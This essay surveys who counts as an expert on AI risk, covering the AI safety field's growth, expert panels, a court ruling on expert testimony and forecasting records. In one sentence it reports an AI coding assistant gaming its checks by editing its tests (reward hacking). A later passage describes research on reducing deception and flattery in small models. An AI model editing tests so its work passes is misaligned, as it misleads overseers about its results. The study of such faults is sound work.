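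The choice of cases also makes alarm look foolish, because none of the four feared disasters has happened. Including damage to the ozone layer would give a different impression. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would cause such damage. Eleven years later, British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that was much worse than anyone had forecast. No list could include a technology that had ended civilization. A fairer test would start with every technology that scientists had warned about by some fixed date, record who had experiments, missing fields and outside review at the time, and only then check which warnings came true.

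## Who is treated as an expert on AI risk, and who decides

When Berg planned the Asilomar meeting, he could have turned to an established field for specialists in gut bacteria. The dangers of advanced AI had no established field, so the first people to study them full time had to build one, and critics say they also appointed themselves its experts.

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for the ways people distinguish scientists from everyone else. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist at the Royal Institution. When Tyndall wanted to keep clergymen out of questions about nature, he described science as practical and tied to observable facts. When he wanted to set scientists apart from engineers, who were practical too, he described it as the search for knowledge for its own sake. Gieryn concluded that scientists make this distinction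 differently depending on whom they are competing with and what they stand to gain.

Tyndall knew more physics than the clergymen, so a line between experts and non-experts can serve someone's interests and still be roughly right. Both sides in the dispute over AI draw such lines. Some critics dismiss talk of AI takeover as science fiction, and some safety researchers treat biased hiring software as somebody else's subject.

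### How the field grew

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety back to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. In 2000 Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, helped found the Singularity Institute, which later became Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom, the philosopher who helped find the flaw in the RHIC safety argument, published an essay on existential risks in 2002 and the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. No university examined anyone in the subject in those years, so in practice readers and donors decided whose work counted.

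Machine learning researchers began to join the field in larger numbers after 2016, when a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper turned broad worries into five research problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, as Claude Code did when it edited its tests. Researchers could study such problems in existing systems and submit the results to ordinary conferences, where reviewers from outside the field could reject them. In 2021 AI safety still had no conference of its own, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), but the big machine learning conferences regularly included workshops on it.

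AI companies then hired safety teams, partly from universities. Sam Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University, took leave to work at Anthropic, and Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on quantum computing, took leave to work at OpenAI. Universities also created posts, and Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 with help from Open Philanthropy. Governments followed in 2023, when Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test AI models.

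*A genealogy of AI safety* counts about 115 organisations in the field by 2026, including funders, policy institutes, training programmes and government bodies. The field's system of review has not kept up. *An Alignment Journal* describes peer review in alignment research as "particularly fragmented", with rushed and weakly motivated conference reviewers and workshops that filter poorly for quality. Many other results appear only as preprints, reports from research organisations or posts on web forums. A person can therefore become well known in AI safety for work that no outside reviewer had the power to reject.

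### A study of the field's habits

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang examined how this community recruits people and produces its claims. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, explains that they first found out what research, fellowships and organisations the field's funders were paying for, and then described what came out of it. They concentrated on four activities:

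- Web forums and career advice, which bring people in and help them find jobs
- Forecasts of what AI will be able to do
- Research papers
- Prize competitions, some with as much as $1 million to share among the winners

The typical recruit to the AI risk field is a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins a forum and goes to work for an AI company. At each stage, people who already share the field's assumptions advise recruits and judge their work. Many of those assumptions come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and from longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future. Ahmed notes that more and more newcomers have no connection with either, but says they still have to pass through institutions that these ideas shaped.

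Much of the money has come from a few sources. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many of the community's projects, but closed within a year when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed fears an "epistemic monoculture", in which one set of ideas crowds out the others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough of their materials for outsiders to check their claims.

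Ahmed and her colleagues show convincingly that the network exists and how it recruits, but they are less able to show how much of the field it covers. Starting from a few funders' grants will turn up people with the same funders, and may miss a professor who studies the same problem on an ordinary research grant. They also chose not to examine other research communities in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is unusually closed. Collins's gravitational-wave physicists, for example, also relied on reputation when they decided which papers to ignore.

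Ahmed sometimes misdescribes what the community believes. She writes that the Bletchley summit's idea of safety extended "hundreds of years" ahead, but Carlsmith's forecast ran only to 2070, and many people in the field expect the danger much sooner.

### The charge of self-certification

Critics, at their strongest, charge that the same few donors paid for the forums, fellowships, prizes and many of the research posts, and that the people who passed through them now tell governments who the experts are. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, adds that the field's ideas suit the technology industry, which has helped to fund the field. Review by computer scientists might not solve this problem. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue in an introduction that a small group of rich industrialists limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications (quoted in Hendrix, 2024,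 *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

Shared funding is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show that the work is bad. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large companies. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, which neither Carlsmith nor Russell does.

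Their method probably made the field look weaker than it is. They searched two academic databases for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", and left out preprints and blogs. This search could easily include a speculative essay about machine consciousness but miss an experiment on reward hacking, which might contain none of those phrases and appear only as a preprint. They also list the investor Marc Andreessen among the people who moved the existential risk agenda into US policy, although he is one of its best-known opponents. But their finding is still awkward for researchers who want outsiders to trust the field's published literature.

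Defenders reply that established fields had neglected the question, so someone else had to start. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, says that safety researchers built their own ecosystem and so "shed academia's baggage", but perhaps lost some of its strengths too. Established fields did neglect the question. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recalls Aaronson's admission in late 2022 that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, and that he had since learned the two communities "despise each other". A survey by Field suggests that many machine learning researchers still don't know the safety literature well. This neglect explains why outsiders founded the field, but it doesn't show that they answered the question well.

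The defenders' better reply is that leading machine learning researchers later joined them. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both had long been known for their work on deep learning and did not owe their standing to safety fellowships, so the network no longer has only its own members to vouch for it. Bareis and colleagues accept that such scientists lend the warnings considerable legitimacy. How much their agreement adds depends on whether they relied on their own evidence or on the same few arguments.

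There is also some evidence against a monoculture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, which found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its own opinions on AI. Schukraft (2023) reports 135 entries and first prizes of $50,000 each. Few funders pay their critics, although Open Philanthropy itself chose which criticisms won.

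The evidence is mixed on whether safety research crowds out ethics research. Roytburg and Miller used keywords, and then a language model, to find papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 that mixed the two. Safety research has evidently not pushed ethics research out of these conferences, although two of the twelve specialize in ethics. Paper counts don't measure who gets funding or ministers' attention, which is mostly what the critics complain about.

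Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same camp, compared with about half expected by chance. Ethics researchers favored collaborators from their own camp nearly as much as safety researchers did (68.2% and 73.5%). These three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two groups of authors, which suggests that the calculation omits authors who had used terms from both subjects, or assigns them to one side. Those authors made up 51% of everyone with at least two papers in the set, so many researchers do not clearly belong to either camp.

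Critics charge that AI risk experts certify their own expertise. This was largely true in the field's first fifteen years, when hardly anyone outside its own network could judge its work. It is much less true of current experiments on AI models, because a hostile researcher can often repeat them. The criticism still applies to estimates of the chance of extinction, which outsiders cannot check by repeating an experiment.

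### Three official panels

Governments have had to choose experts while the AI safety and AI ethics camps still disagree. They have no accepted definition of AI safety to rely on. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds no consensus on which research topics belong to the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists four ways of handling the tension between safety and ethics: fighting the other side, ignoring it, working separately alongside it, and looking for problems to solve together. Officials have mostly chosen to let the two sides work separately.

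The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and left the other subjects to bodies such as the new UN panel. The 2026 edition still covers some present harms, including fraud, sexual deepfakes and effects on jobs. In Collins and colleagues' terms, narrowing the scope was a choice of framing, and it also changed which experts the report needed.

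More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Bengio as chair. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft, as did 24 senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept. Most of the senior advisers are computer scientists, but they include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and John McDermid, who studies the safety of engineered systems. None is an obvious specialist in military strategy, which is needed to assess Carlsmith's fifth premise.

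This list doesn't closely match the closed circle that critics describe. It includes two of the best-known sceptics about AI doom, Arvind Narayanan (an adviser) and Sayash Kapoor (a writer), as well as Kasirzadeh. Other writers work at organisations with roots in effective altruism, such as Forethought and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The report lists everyone's employer and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its reviewers. But its account of the process includes no rule on conflicts of interest and no explanation of who picked the writers or how.

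The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chooses its members more formally. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to write yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Minkara explains that members serve for three years in a personal capacity and come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Draft terms from the United Nations (2025) called for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields", a mix of disciplines, and balance between regions and between men and women. The terms encouraged but did not require candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

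The UN General Assembly approved the AI panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine's delegate said that one member had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a large state-owned bank, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Countries voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not reject that person and accept the other 39. Someone needs the power to act on a conflict of interest once it is disclosed.

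The European Union has the strictest rule on independence. Article 68 of its AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the officials who enforce the law on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission selects up to 60 members under rules it adopted in 2025. Members must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of any company that provides AI systems, and publish a declaration of their interests. The panel can also send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, which neither of the other groups can do.

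| | *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Governments nominate the advisory panel; no published method for choosing writers | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly votes | The European Commission |
| Size | Over 30 writers, over 100 experts in all | 40 | Up to 60 |
| Expertise | Mostly computing, with some economics, social science and policy | AI and related fields | Scientific or technical expertise in AI |
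| Company staff | Comment on drafts | Can be members | Cannot be members if they work for AI providers |
| Conflicts of interest | Lists employers | Draft terms encouraged disclosure | Independence rule and public declarations |

Keeping company staff off a panel removes an obvious bias, but those staff know things about unreleased models that nobody else does. Letting companies comment while independent writers decide is probably the best compromise, provided the writers can tell when a comment is self-serving. The EU's emphasis on technical skill suits a panel that judges whether a particular model is dangerous, but would suit a panel on extinction less well, because several of Carlsmith's premises are about politics and law. None of the published criteria includes a record of accurate forecasts.

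### What courts ask of an expert

American judges have to decide which experts a jury may hear, and they have written rules for it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, witnesses may give an expert opinion if their training or experience qualifies them and the opinion is relevant and reliable. The Supreme Court explained how to judge reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), one of the Bendectin lawsuits. A judge can consider:

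- Whether anyone can test the claim, and whether anyone has
- Whether other scientists have reviewed it
- How often the method gives wrong answers
- Whether there are standards for using the method
- Whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

A forecast that AI will cause human extinction does badly on most of these points. Nobody can test it in time to use the result, nobody knows the method's error rate, and the relevant scientists disagree. Courts do hear other forecasts, such as how long an injured worker would probably have lived, but actuaries can base those on records of millions of past lives.

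A judge had to apply the rules to AI risk in 2026. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, for abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers hired Stuart Russell as an expert on AI safety. At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk to humanity from human-level AI at 1 to 3% a year for ten years, according to Local News Matters. That comes to about 10% to 26% over the decade. The lawyer argued that Russell had no scientific basis for the figure and that it might make jurors fear for their own families.

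Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found Russell qualified in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (25 March 2026) because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published widely on its safety. She allowed three of his opinions: that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn more about how to control it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite those risks. She excluded the fourth, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

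Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". She added that, to the extent that Russell's opinion relied on unsupported numbers, the danger of unfairly influencing the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

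In the same order, the judge considered an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. Nobody can test that figure either, since it depends on what OpenAI would have become without him. But she found that Wazzan had adequately explained how he reached it, starting from Musk's share of the early funding. A witness who explained and defended each premise behind a probability of catastrophe would at least answer her complaint about borrowed numbers. She might still exclude the forecast because it is untestable or would frighten the jury.

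The judge repeated on 30 April that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She also told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that Russell, who was paid $5,000 an hour, testified about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and the large advantage the first company to build human-level AI would have. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never reached the merits of his claim, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge decided only what this witness could tell this jury, so the case should not be cited as a finding on whether the risk of extinction is real.

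Russell's third opinion raises the problem of trespassing because he is a computer scientist, and the incentives of companies and governments are a matter for economists and political scientists. The judge accepted his long experience in AI, his policy work and his evidence of huge private investment as a sufficient basis for the opinion. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* recommends a stricter rule: judges should exclude witnesses who recognizably leave their field, even if they warn the jury that they are no longer speaking as experts.

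The stricter rule makes sense when a lawyer could easily call someone from the right field, as Musk's lawyers could have here, because jurors may remember the professor's testimony but forget the warning that came with it. But if a court applied the rule to the whole question of whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, it would have to exclude everyone, since nobody is an expert on all of it. The lawyers would need to call several witnesses, such as a machine learning researcher on how training shapes a system's goals and an economist on why companies would deploy it anyway, and limit each to their own part of the question.

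## Checking whether good judgement could have been learned, and what the track records show

A record of accurate forecasts is good evidence of judgement, though none of the official panels lists it in its published criteria. Few people who argue about AI have such a record, so it helps to ask first whether anyone in the speaker's position could have learned good judgement.

### When experience teaches

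In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, after years of disagreeing about how far to trust experts' hunches. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, and Kahneman had studied professionals who were confident and wrong. They concluded that a hunch deserves trust if two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular, so that what people can observe now is a good guide to what will happen.
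- The person has practised in it for a long time, with prompt and clear feedback.

Experienced nurses on wards for premature babies can sometimes tell that a baby has an infection before blood tests show it. Infections have early signs, and the nurse soon learns whether the hunch was right. People who pick shares also get plenty of feedback, but they lack reliable signs to learn from, because any clue that everyone can see has usually moved the price already. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can feel just as confident when they have neither reliable signs nor feedback.

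People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In one story, a physician in the early twentieth century seemed good at spotting patients who were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues and did not wash his hands afterwards, so he was infecting the people whose illness he predicted. AI forecasts could also help make themselves true, though in a milder way, since a forecast of fast progress may attract money that speeds up progress.

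James Shanteau, another psychologist, compared professions in 1992. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tended to judge well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers tended to judge badly. He thought the tasks explained much of the difference. Experts do better when a task has features like these:

- It concerns things, not human behaviour.
- The things stay much the same over time.
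- Similar cases keep coming up.
- Feedback is available.
- People can break the problem into parts and analyse them objectively.
- Everyone accepts that there will be some errors.

The danger from advanced AI has almost none of the features that help people learn good judgement. People can break the problem into parts, as Carlsmith did, but several of the parts concern how companies and governments behave, and AI systems change every few months. The table sorts some questions about AI by how much anyone could have learned about them from experience.

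| Question | How regular is the subject? | When does the answer arrive? | Can practice help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a present model edit its own tests? | Very, over many runs | Within hours | Yes |
| What will the best model score on a benchmark (a standard test) next year? | Fairly, because scores often follow a trend | Within a year | Yes, until the trend changes |
| How will governments react to a serious AI accident? | Slightly, judging by other technologies | After years | A little |
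| When will AI do every job better than people? | Nobody knows | Once, perhaps after decades | Hardly |
| Will AI wipe out humanity? | Nobody knows | If the answer is yes, too late to learn from it | No |

The second row is more encouraging than it may seem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 AI researchers that Katja Grace began in 2016. It notes that nobody can predict single breakthroughs, but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. It also cites a long study in which crude statistical extrapolation predicted events better than political experts did. So a person may learn to forecast benchmark scores and still have no special skill at the questions in the third row, where politics matters most.

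These conditions apply to hunches. Someone who gives reasons can be right about an event nobody has experienced, as astronomers were when they calculated the return of Halley's comet. But no career, however long, could have trained a person's hunches about the last two rows.

### Fields that only insiders can judge

A car owner who knows nothing about engines can still tell a good mechanic from a bad one by whether the car starts. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields without such a test, where people need expertise to recognize the experts. Moral judgement and the appreciation of art are probably examples. In these fields, even careful and sincere people whose judgement is slightly bad may choose bad advisers, whose advice makes their judgement worse.

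Anyone can compare forecasts of next year's benchmark scores with the results, but outsiders have almost no way to check forecasts of human extinction. Much of AI safety research lies between the two, because outsiders can check whether an experiment worked but not whether it was worth doing.

An outsider can at least check whether experts agree. This is a weak test, since a whole field can share a mistake, but if experts contradict one another, many of them must be wrong. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured agreement among ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, and four of the researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

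At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, and tossing a coin would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues looked only at scores after the discussion in which a researcher reported strong confidence. They then built a test from 92 pairs in which such a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores matched those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. (For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.)

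Some arithmetic shows what these numbers could mean. If two people judge independently, and each picks the better proposal with probability *p*, they agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 53% then means each person was right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% means about 87%. The researchers probably share some mistakes, because they came from only two organisations, so the true figures are probably lower. There may also be no single right answer. About a fifth of the disagreements arose because researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Slightly more arose from different expectations, for example about how future AI systems will behave.

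The 77% therefore shows that experienced researchers can often recognize the same large differences in quality when they feel sure. It doesn't show that they are right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results. For ordinary judgements in the field, 53% is the better guide, so if one safety researcher calls a line of work hopeless, it is probably worth asking a second.

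A second study from 2026 seems to show that experience in AI safety is worth little. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults in small AI models, such as deception and flattering the user. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and saw the score before proposing another. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which the team then tested.

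Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, averaged over several runs, while ideas from six researchers closed 20% on average. This comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage because it sets the best of more than 150 attempts in a run against the researchers' average. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

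The agents also had a regular task and a score after every attempt, which Kahneman and Klein say people need to learn good judgement. The humans got one attempt and no feedback. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result less as a contest than as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the measurements and agents searching for methods. The study is strong evidence that AI agents can reduce faults that someone already knows how to measure, but it provides little evidence about who can judge dangers that nobody can measure. On the 92 pairs of proposals, the best AI model matched the researchers' preferences only 60% of the time, and most models did no better than chance.

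### How to score a forecast

Forecasting tournaments provide the feedback that most arguments about AI lack. Scorers usually rely on a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 25%, and it happens. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.25 − 1)², or about 0.56. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and about 0.06. Anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

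Forecasters get the best average score by giving their honest probability. If a type of event happens a quarter of the time, a forecaster who says 25% will average about 0.19 and one who says 10% will average about 0.21, where lower is better. That gap is small compared with the luck in any single question. The better forecaster would need to answer about 130 independent questions to be clearly ahead, and few people have answered that many about AI.

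Brier scores are hard to compare across tournaments, because questions vary in difficulty and some tournaments use a version of the formula that doubles every score. Within a tournament they can be very informative. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites a pooled score of 0.146 for superforecasters, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for other participants. It adds that real problems are messier than the clear-cut questions used in tournaments. A question such as "will AI be a disaster?" has to become something like "will more than a tenth of humanity die within five years?" before anyone can score it, and part of the original worry may get lost.

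### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of this kind for catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups.

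Both greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems achieved. The last two columns give Brier scores, calculated as if each result had been a simple yes-or-no question.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
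| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions the groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. Both groups expected too much progress there, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts in both fields expected more progress than superforecasters did, but they were closer to the truth only about AI. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters did not, or they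 may have shared specialists' usual optimism in a field where optimism happened to be more accurate.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than someone who simply assumed no change, or who assumed the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though even it did not clearly beat the trend. So for a question about next year's numbers, a reader can start from the trend and ask what reason the speaker gives for expecting something different.

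### Forecasts of AI before and since

Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers once looked highly accurate. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked its predictions for 32 milestones and found that, of those he could grade, six were too early and six too late. The researchers expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it did so that year.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly different researchers, and nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and reached five of the nine, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as beating top poker players.

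Alexander suspects that many of the forecasters had no real model of progress and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who always says "about seven years" will seem accurate if asked seven years before the event, but badly wrong if asked a month before. A single successful prediction is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, even from a large panel. A better test is whether forecasters revise their dates sensibly as new evidence arrives.

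Some people improve with feedback. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress. Kahneman and Klein would predict this improvement in people who know the subject and see their results, although one contest can't show how general it is.

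A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), tries to give a larger group the same chance. It surveys 339 experts every month, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). These four types of expert differed little in their forecasts, but individuals differed a lot. When asked for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, a quarter said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. So someone who contrasts what economists think about AI progress with what computer scientists think is probably reporting one economist's view.

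The panel has been too slow so far. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Soon after that survey closed, a model solved 33%, the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. (A reader of that post observed that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them.)

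In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, graded several groups' forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies, who have a financial interest in optimism, were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a reader would have done well to expect whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

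The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes a rapid rise to superintelligence. Its contributors included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had studied philosophy and worked at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, a successful competitive forecaster; and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist whom Pinker was answering, who helped with the writing. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

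That was too fast, but it compares well with most expert forecasts, which were too slow. It also suggests that people can forecast AI capabilities well without a conventional career in computer science. The table compares some of these forecasts with what happened. It includes a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI-related careers, that the research organisation Epoch AI analysed with two partners.

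| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 (Todd) | AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium problem, around 2054 | OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters (Todd) | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
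| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 88% on the same benchmark by the end of 2025 | About 81% |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | $16 billion in annualized revenue for three AI companies at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 2% of Americans name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.6% |

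### When the forecaster is an AI system

Readers can now also consult AI forecasting systems. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on later questions.

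Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. It adds that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a system may be mostly repeating the crowd. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its objections are fair, and the institute itself lists the old baseline as a caveat.

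Newer evidence favours AI forecasters. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, citing ForecastBench and a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup. A reader who wants a probability for a short-range event no longer needs to rely on a commentator with no track record.

The systems are less useful for the argument about catastrophe. Carlsmith's premises after the first are conditional, and about a year earlier AI forecasters had done significantly worse on conditional questions. The specialists Alexander consulted thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters on these. The systems have also underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI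 announced a solution within months.

### Why these records can mislead

Most of the questions in these records measure one thing, the general improvement of AI models. A person who expected fast improvement in 2022 would have done well on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all together. Statisticians can estimate how much independent evidence such questions provide. If *n* results all have the same correlation *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as

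*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. That correlation is only an illustration, but it shows why someone who got ten AI benchmarks right may have made one good guess about the trend. If the trend changed, all ten forecasts could fail together.

Scorers also choose whom to grade, over what period and how. Todd graded 18 months in which progress had sped up, so anyone who had predicted fast progress did well. He had himself argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, although he also reports his own misses. A scorer who began in 2016 and included Hinton's advice about radiologists would give lower marks to people who expected fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and their result depends on how they averaged it. Averaging over categories of prediction gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while averaging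 over single predictions gave 75% to 84%. They explained their choice and published the individual grades, so critics can recalculate the result. The 2022 tournament and LEAP are more reliable in this respect because the organisers chose the questions and participants before anyone knew the answers.

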